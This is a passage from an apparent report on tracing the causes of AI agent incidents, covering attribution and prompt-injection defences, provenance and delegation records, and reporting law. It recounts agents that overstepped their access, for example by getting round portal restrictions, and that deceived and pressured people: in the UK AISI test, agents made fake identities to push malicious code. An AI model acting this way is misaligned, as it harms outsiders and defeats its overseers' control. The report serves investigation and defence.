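Removing one text at a time also fails to reveal influence when either of two texts would have been enough to cause the action. Suppose the approval had repeated the words "safe to delete", and that the probability of deletion is 0.95 with the summary, the approval or both, and 0.05 with neither. Removing only one of them leaves the probability at 0.95, so each scores zero, although together they raise it by 90 percentage points.

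Qian and colleagues deal with this by also testing whether a sentence is sufficient by itself:

```
drop   =  log P(action, whole context) − log P(action, context without the sentence)
hold   =  log P(action, the sentence alone) − log P(action, whole context)
score  =  drop + hold
```

If each of the two messages alone keeps the probability at 0.95, both score 0. An irrelevant sentence that alone leaves the probability at 0.05 scores about −2.9, so the duplicates now rank above the irrelevant text.

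Before scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues narrow the search by showing the model the run one part at a time and noting where the action suddenly becomes more likely. They tried this on eight runs they had constructed with an open-weight model. In 94% of cases, the top-scoring sentence was one that five human readers had all marked, compared with 81% for removal alone.

In one run, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The sentence the method ranked highest was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800. In another run, the method picked out an injected instruction in an email that had led an assistant to send private address data to a stranger. Eight constructed runs are too few to show how well the method works elsewhere, and the human readers judged causes only by reading.

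### ContextCite and random removals

Removing parts one by one takes a separate calculation for every part, and never removes two duplicates together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that removes many parts at once:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability that the model would write the answer it originally gave.
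4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which parts are present.

```
log( p / (1 − p) )  ≈  b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

p    = probability of the original answer, given this copy
vᵢ   = 1 if part i is present, 0 if it is missing
wᵢ   = score of part i
b    = a constant
```

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suit a linear model better than a probability because they aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. The method fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets an investigator make fewer copies than there are sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

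Removing messages at random also reveals duplicates. In the accounts example, about a quarter of the copies would lack both messages with the words "safe to delete", and the deletion would become unlikely in those copies. A linear model of the plain probabilities would give each message a weight of 0.45, so both would be noticed. However, the model would wrongly predict that removing just one message lowers the probability by 45 percentage points.

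Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two collections of questions, using two small open-weight models. With 32 copies, it matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. Another alternative used the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. It came close to ContextCite with one model but did badly with the other. When the researchers injected instructions into the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

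They also distinguish text that caused a statement from text that supports it. An agent may cite a policy that fits its answer even if it didn't use that policy to produce the answer, so the agent's citation isn't enough for an audit.

The calculation requires the probability of a particular action, which is available from an open-weight model but not from many hosted models. An investigator of a hosted model can sample its choices repeatedly instead, but detecting small influences this way is slow. She would need about 210 samples of each version of the context to tell the coordinator's 0.05 from zero. She could also use a smaller open-weight model as a stand-in. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways of doing this, which save time but lose some accuracy.

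### How well tracing works on agents

Agent runs are harder to trace than answers to questions, because the cause may lie many steps before the action. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 runs and labelled the main cause of one action in each, with help from AI models. For unsafe actions, removal ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of cases when it came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when it came earlier. A likely reason is that once an agent has copied an injected instruction into its own plan, removing the original may make little difference.

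Chen, Sun and colleagues assign one main cause to each action, but an action can have different sources depending on what the auditor wants to know. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor who asks which rule governed the cancellation will find it in the airline's policy, while one who asks where the agent got the reservation number will find it in the customer's message. In the accounts run, the authority for a deletion came from the administrator, the account numbers from the search agent, and the assurance that the accounts were safe to delete from the summarising agent.

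Their method takes the auditor's question as input. A small open-weight model reads the record and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number. The method calculates which words in the history most affect the model's preference between the two, and gives extra weight to words close in meaning to the question. It combines the rankings of three such models, and when their first choices differ, another model chooses among their top candidates.

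This system found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models tested. Newer models might do better. Liu and colleagues stress that their traces describe the visible history and do not establish what happened inside the acting model. The scores measure what would have influenced three small models that took no part in the run.

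### Locating and blocking injected instructions

After a successful attack, an investigator wants to find the exact text the attacker planted, so that she can remove it and find out who wrote it. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts attribution methods to this task in long contexts, and *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights. In an example from *AttnTrace*, an academic paper contains a hidden request for a positive review, and the method can trace the resulting review back to that request.

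*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the planted text without measuring its influence. It splits a document where the meaning shifts and uses a specially trained detector to find segments that contain instructions. It then searches nearby for other text that belongs to the attack and doesn't fit the rest of the document. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which agents encounter injected instructions, it scored between 0.81 and 0.96 depending on the type of task, where 1 means a perfect match with the planted text. The attacks succeeded in between 23% and 92% of cases before the researchers removed the text it had found, and in 6% or fewer afterwards.

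On a second collection of tasks, PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while removal-based methods scored between 0.25 and 0.76. These lower scores are compatible with ContextCite's success rate of over 95% because the tests measured different things. ContextCite only had to rank a planted passage first, while the test by Jia and colleagues required finding all of the planted text and nothing else. Their test also included attacks that the model had not obeyed, where influence is a poor guide to which text is malicious. PromptLocate is also limited, because it runs only after somebody has detected an attack.

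AttriGuard (He et al.) applies the removal test during the run, before the agent acts. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard has it choose again with the same history, but with the outside material reworded to keep the facts and weaken any commands. If the agent no longer makes essentially the same call, AttriGuard treats the original call as the probable result of an injection.

No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard across four models and two sets of tasks. With the defence in place, agents were about 3% less useful and used about twice as many tokens. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% against the other leading defences. He et al. acknowledge that they cannot prove AttriGuard secure.

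They also exclude cases where the user gives outside text full control. A user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file in effect gives authority to anyone who can edit the file. A removal test can show that the list caused an action, but judging whether the action was legitimate requires a record of who was allowed to edit the list.

### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the record of where each piece of information came from and what it was used for. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording the source of each important input, when an agent retrieved it, which agent consumed it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered an agent's memory. Software can join such records into a graph by linking each item to the step that produced it and to the items that step received. For the accounts run, the graph would contain these links:

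```
item                   produced by                  from
request                administrator                -
instruction            step 1, coordinator          request
412 rows with 9 flags  step 2, search agent         instruction, database
summary and list       step 3, summarising agent    instruction, rows
approval               step 4, checking agent       instruction, summary and list
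deletion               step 5, execution agent      instruction, summary and list, approval
```

The engineer can follow the graph's links from the deletion back through the summary to the rows and their nine flags. She couldn't do this with the parent links in the original log. The graph also shows her which texts to compare at each step.

If the graph is complete, text with no path to an action can't have affected it, while text with a path only possibly did. When agents pass on everything they have read, almost every earlier item has a path to every later action. Researchers who trace computer intrusions call this dependency explosion. An investigator can use the graph to rule out most of a large record and then apply removal tests to what remains.

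The main drawback is that every program that moves data has to record the links, including programs that read and write shared files or an agent's memory. Agents may also communicate in ways nobody planned, and a graph built only from approved handoffs would omit those exchanges. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

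### Labels that follow the data

Software can also use provenance to stop an action. It labels each item, for example marking a web page as untrusted or a medical file as secret. Each step's output inherits the labels of all its inputs, so it is only as trustworthy as the least trusted input and as secret as the most secret one. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. The policy might forbid the agent from sending an email if an untrusted document could have determined the recipient.

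Two systems from 2025 apply this idea to agents. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside data, and a program tracks where each value came from. In FIDES, from Microsoft, the planning model chooses each step as it goes, but the system can keep untrusted results in variables that the model can refer to without reading.

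If the software and the policy are correct, such a system can guarantee that an untrusted document was not the reason an agent chose a restricted action, whereas a removal test can only estimate this. The guarantee makes agents less flexible, since a plan made before reading any outside data can't be changed in response to that data. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL also stopped every fixed attack, but usefulness fell by about 20% and the agents used about five times as many tokens. These figures come from the developers of a competing defence. Jia and colleagues add that attackers can still do harm through actions that a policy allows, and that the right policy is hard to write for a task that changes partway through.

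Labels could have saved the nine accounts, even though no attacker was involved. If the database had labelled the nine rows "legal hold", the software would have passed the label on to the summary and the list, whatever the summarising agent wrote. The deletion tool could then have blocked the request. But if the label covered the whole list, the tool would also have blocked deletion of the 403 accounts that the administrator wanted gone. A separate label for each account number avoids this as long as ordinary software copies the list. If a model writes the list out again, the software can't trace each number to its row and has to label them all.

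### Agent identity and delegation

An auditor needs a delegation record to find out who had the right to order an action, because a graph of data doesn't show this. The record shows who gave a task to whom, with what permissions and for how long. SC Media advises investigators to start with the credential that the acting agent used and work back, one delegation at a time, to the person who first authorised the task. It suggests testing whether a company can produce this chain of delegations for any active agent within two minutes.

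Tracing fails if several agents share an account or borrow a user's credentials, because the target system can't distinguish them. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and a named owner. Infosecurity Magazine adds that software outside the model should make each permission decision and record which version of the policy it applied. Otherwise, the only evidence that an action was allowed may be the agent's own claim.

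Keeping such records takes continuous work because somebody has to register every agent and update its permissions as its tasks change. SC Media acknowledges that most organisations lack a detailed enough register, and recommends starting with a manual list of the agents that could do the most damage. Both articles offer advice but report no measurements of how well it works.

A company's internal records may not help an organisation that its agents harm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency that should have been told, received no notice until 10 September. A credential that identified the agent and its owner to the portal could have let the agency begin its own investigation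 sooner.

Delegation records show what an agent was permitted to do, but not what caused it to act. The chain of delegation may lead back to the operator's own mistake, such as a misconfigured prompt in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In the accounts run, it leads back to the administrator, whose request covered only 403 of the 412 accounts. The execution agent's credential evidently allowed it to delete all 412, so the database did not block the deletions. If the company had issued a credential that excluded accounts under legal hold, the database would have protected the other nine, regardless of what the agents had read or written.

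## Looking for causes in the design, training and supervision of the system

An investigator of the deleted accounts who stops after naming step 3 will miss several possible repairs. The company could have issued a narrower credential, sent the checking agent the search result, or had a person approve every bulk deletion. These repairs address contributing factors, which are conditions of design, training, instruction or supervision that made a harmful action more likely.

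### Why a faulty step may explain little

An agent's step is one sample of what it might have written, and in the invented reruns most of the summarising agent's own summaries led to harm. Because the agent writes a new summary in each run, the engineer can reduce future harm only by changing whatever makes harmful summaries so common, such as the instruction to write one short line, or by limiting the damage a bad summary can do.

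One condition can also produce different faulty steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An investigator looking for the decisive step would have found a different one in each case, but the same outside partner had built all four tests. In each test, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the model connected to the open internet. Correcting that mistake would have done more to prevent the incidents than correcting any one of the four steps.

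People who agree that investigators should look beyond the harmful step itself may still disagree about where to look. One expert told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warned that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. On this view, an investigator should examine permissions and test design. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful, which is a reason to examine training.

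### A framework borrowed from accident investigation

Aviation investigators have long sorted causes by how far they lie from the accident. Their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach and divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

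- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the program that connects a model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

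Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues attribute them to the system and its context. They use the word "cognitive" for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that it has a human-like mind. In the accounts example, the framework might produce this list:

| Kind of factor | In the accounts run | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| System: instructions | The summarising agent has to write one short line | The engineer who wrote the instruction |
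| System: training | The model may have learned to drop qualifications for brevity | The model's developer |
| System: scaffolding | The checking agent gets the summary but not the search result | The engineer who designed the handoffs |
| Contextual: tools | The execution agent's credential covers every account | The database administrator |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The summary leaves out nine flags | Nobody directly |
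| Cognitive: understanding | The checking agent approves the list on too little information | Nobody directly |

The last two rows describe the faulty steps, 3 and 4, but the repairs are in the first four rows. The entry about training is a guess. Ezell and colleagues present their framework as a way to generate hypotheses, which an investigator then has to examine.

Some failures have no faulty step. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users. The company later wrote that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators could not have learned this from the transcript of a single conversation. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each version of a model, covering new training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding, so that investigators can check whether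 a recent update introduced a fault.

They also recommend two levels of disclosure. The incident report would name the exact model and the tools, and include logs with sensitive details removed. The developer would keep the complete logs and the system's documentation for investigators who ask for them. In serious cases, it would also let investigators run the same version of the model.

Public information is rarely enough to establish why an AI system did harm. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. They identified a possible factor of each kind in the framework: Copilot's scaffolding had not filtered the email, the attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read, and the model followed the command hidden in that text. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken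 the command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway.

The framework covers supervision less fully. Two of the four levels in the aviation scheme concern managers and organisations, but none of Ezell and colleagues' three categories is specifically about them. If the company in the accounts example had decided that bulk deletions needed no human approval, an investigator would have to add that decision to the list herself.

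### METR's proposal for investigating propensities

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of misalignment incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

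The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions. Some concern the extent and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people, and did several copies of a model work together?
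- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

METR's remaining questions are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove its cause. These questions matter because a developer can block the route an agent used without changing the agent's tendency to look for such routes.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with a language model. A search could show how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For example, if the summarising model had often dropped exceptions in training and still received high scores, that would be a plausible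 explanation for the missing flags.

Such a finding would still be a correlation. METR says it would help to run an ablation, which means removing part of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This is like removing a sentence from an agent's context, but it takes far more work, because the developer has to repeat at least some of the training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings earlier.

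A company that only rents a model can't carry out most of this programme. It can test its own instructions and permissions, but only the developer has the training data.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident of its own in the summer of 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains the incident mainly through contributing factors.

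AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The test team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Its staff learned from the transcripts what the agents had been trying to do. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand.

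Nineteen unsanctioned actions were found in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people and to influence other AI systems. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

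Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. AISI had set up the runs as separate tests, but one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An investigator who read only a later run would not have known where those accounts came from.

AISI says the agents did all this to complete the task they had been set. It names several factors that contributed:

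- The agent persisted with a difficult goal and kept looking for other routes. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so that the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the intended scope.
- The internet was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.
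- The instructions did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or manipulating people. It had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such instructions.

AISI does not accept the misconfigured prompt as a full explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The mistake may still have made the behaviour more common. An agent that sees no permitted solution has a reason to look for a forbidden one, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. AISI could measure the mistake's effect by comparing runs with and without it.

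The test was designed to give the agents open internet access in every run, so that access can't explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not. But without it, the agents could not have reached outsiders in any run, so it may still be the best factor to remove.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, which suggests that training mattered too. These rates are less reliable than they look, because agents that reuse each other's accounts are not independent samples.

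AISI also lists what limited the damage, including the maintainer's refusal and the caution of a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases worse damage was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. It plans to address the causal factors it found with tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

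### Testing the factors and assigning responsibility

A sceptic might reply that almost anything can be called a contributing factor. Every harmful run has many background conditions, and an investigator who lists a dozen of them is unlikely to be proved wrong, whereas one who names a decisive step makes a claim that others can test. A long list can also result in nobody being held responsible, because AISI could point to how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and Anthropic could point to AISI's prompt and its open internet connection.

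Investigators can test some contributing factors by changing one and rerunning the agent. Anthropic did this with the transcript of the most serious AISI run. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point before the attack, it began the attack in 83% of reruns. When they edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%, according to Infobae. The agent's understanding of its situation therefore had a large effect on whether it attacked.

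The same reruns provide evidence about the model itself. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of reruns under similar conditions. This suggests that something specific to Mythos 5 contributed. However, the other models were continuing Mythos 5's transcript and might not have reached that point on their own.

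A warning helped much less once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this momentum, and says the agent's own progress notes made the plan look already validated. The method may account for some of the effect, since Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore text that researchers insert into their reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a safety check works better before an agent begins a risky plan than during it.

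On the same day, 23 October, AISI published a separate investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. These experiments make it less likely that the agent was honestly confused, as an investigator who had read only the original transcript might have concluded. They also suggest that a clearer prompt would not have been enough.

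Causes in training are much harder to establish, and much of what people say about them after an incident is untested. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. More reruns of the same kind can't easily settle this, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in all of them.

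A more practical answer to the problem of blame is to link each factor to the person or organisation that could have changed it, as in the last column of the accounts table. Several people can each be fully responsible for their own decision. AISI linked one factor to itself when it said it had been too slow to reconsider internet access. But AISI was reporting on its own test and Anthropic on its own model, and each had an interest in how the explanation turned out. AISI says it intends to work with METR on an independent review. The two were still discussing its scope when AISI published the report.

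### Who must keep logs and report incidents

Some laws already require parts of the record that an investigator needs. The main duties in the European Union and two US states are these:

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and the organisations that use the systems | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
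| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Report and investigate serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | Document and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
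| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed its high-risk duties in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply to systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and credit, before they apply to AI built into regulated products. An agent that tidies up a company's user accounts would probably not count as high-risk, so the company in the example might have no duty under these rules to keep a log.

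Under Article 73 of the AI Act, after a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Without such a rule, a provider trying to repair the system could destroy the version that investigators need to rerun.

For the most capable models, a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events and "a root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

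The state laws are narrower than their names suggest. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the law might not cover an attack that only exposed data. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, complained that federal reporting was "still voluntary", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

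The US government has also acted without a new law. In October 2026, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify organisations that their models had affected and to remedy the incidents, as reported in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, among other things. Notification lets an affected organisation start its own inquiry, but doesn't give it access to the model or its training data.

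### Who can compel an investigation

The European Commission comes closest to the power METR's proposal would require. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. The provision concerns compliance and systemic risk, so it does not guarantee an investigation after every serious incident.

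In the United States, outside investigation still depends largely on the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry and leading developers have signed a White House accord on external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. For example, OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and earlier incidents in training were outside its scope, according to a METR statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026).

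Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access similar to an employee's. Such access could let an evaluator examine training and interview staff, as METR wants. But Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

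METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide. METR's list of its updates, which runs to 5 November, contains no report on them, but it also omits METR's report on Hugging Face, so a report on the incidents may still exist. METR has published other work on Anthropic since September. One example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that a longer METR report in November, on the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, was separate from the incident investigation.

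METR's involvement had already led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

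Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, has begun to investigate without waiting for a company's permission. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026, based on traces that agents left on the public internet. One describes agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In another, a volunteer links models from three developers to attempts to get around website restrictions, and says that no attempt is known to have succeeded.

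These reports can reveal incidents that no company has disclosed, and outsiders can compare the reports with the companies' own accounts. But they seldom identify the contributing factors. In two of the five, the model and its operator are unknown, so outsiders can't ask what instructions the agent had, who supervised it or how its developer trained it.

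## Whether a failure has one responsible agent and step

Most research on failure attribution assumes that a failed run has one decisive step, taken by one responsible agent. An investigator who looks for contributing factors expects several causes, and wouldn't be surprised if two careful colleagues named different steps. They might disagree partly because researchers use at least two definitions of a decisive step, which can give different answers for the same run.

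### Two rules for the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When, start from the steps that somebody has judged to be mistakes. They imagine replacing one mistaken action with a correct one and leaving all earlier steps as they were. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake is decisive. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, in which case they choose the earliest:

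```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

a mistake at step t is decisive if
    Z(original run) = 1  and  Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

decisive step = the earliest t that meets this condition
```

In the accounts example, a correct summary at step 3 would have saved the nine accounts, and so would a refusal at step 4. Step 3 came earlier, so it is the decisive step. Steps 1 and 2 don't qualify, because the coordinator and the search agent made no mistake.

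For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and hold the agent that acted there responsible:

```
failure is inevitable at step t if
    every feasible continuation after steps 1 to t ends in failure

decisive step = the earliest t at which failure is inevitable
```

They add that a run is still recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the mistake. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should have caught it lets it pass, so they attribute the failure to the verifier. By the same reasoning, the decisive step in the accounts run is step 4, because the checking agent was supposed to compare the list with the request and could have refused.

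This answer depends on what counts as feasible. The checking agent never received the flags and had no tool to look them up, so it would probably have approved that summary almost every time. An engineer who judged by reruns might therefore say that failure was inevitable by step 3. Another engineer might take "every" literally and say that failure became inevitable only with the deletion at step 5. In the invented figures, the execution agent requested the full deletion 95% of the time, so a few continuations after step 4 would still have spared the accounts. Chen and colleagues avoid that result by considering each agent's role, but roles do not appear in their formula.

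Shah proposes that an investigator rerun each step many times, letting the agent choose again, and pick the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. In the accounts run, a new summary spares the nine accounts about 30% of the time, while a new decision by the checking agent about the original summary almost never does, so the point of commitment is step 3. If the checking agent had received the flags and approved the list through a rare lapse, the point of commitment would be step 4.

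### How far experts agree

The three experts who labelled Who&When followed guidelines that differ from the paper's formal rule. They chose an agent first and then one of that agent's steps. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the agent with the most serious mistake, even if another agent had made a mistake earlier. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. A label is therefore an expert's judgement of seriousness, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective.

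The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until everyone agreed. Zhang and colleagues show the initial disagreement only in a chart. Ma and colleagues, the developers of DoVer, put it at about 20% on average. The chart covers only votes on labels that an expert had already marked as uncertain, so the 20% figure does not apply to all 184 failures. When an expert felt sure of a label, a second expert looked at it only in a final check for consistency.

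Chen and colleagues measured agreement on TraceElephant with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by guessing:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before any discussion, the experts' alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. If two people choosing steps at random would disagree 95% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 would mean that the experts disagreed about the step in roughly a third of cases.

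Krippendorff's rule of thumb allows tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, so the agent labels pass and the step labels fall just short. It is also unclear how many runs the two values cover, because alpha requires at least two labels per run. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the runs among the experts and do not say how many runs had more than one first-round label. The experts later agreed on every case, which makes the labels consistent, but people can also agree on one answer when two are reasonable.

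Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When labels and found 14 doubtful. In 7 of the 14, they saw no clear mistake at the labelled step, and in 5, the doubt came from coordination between agents. In one of these 5, the coordinator told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues consider it inappropriate to blame either agent alone.

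*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement for a single answer. Three hired experts independently examined every step of 289 runs, marked any step that had contributed to the failure, and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

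These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about main causes. The experts could mark any number of steps, so one strict expert who marked every small slip would add many steps that no one else marked, even if all three agreed on the worst mistake. Still, the study is good evidence that experts who can name several steps often do, and that they don't name the same ones.

### Failures that occur between agents

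Another approach is to classify the failure without choosing a step. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers based it on a close analysis of 150 traces and refined the definitions by repeatedly testing whether different annotators applied them the same way. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa also corrects for chance, but the annotators had already worked on the definitions together, so this value isn't comparable with TraceElephant's first-round values. The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

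MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

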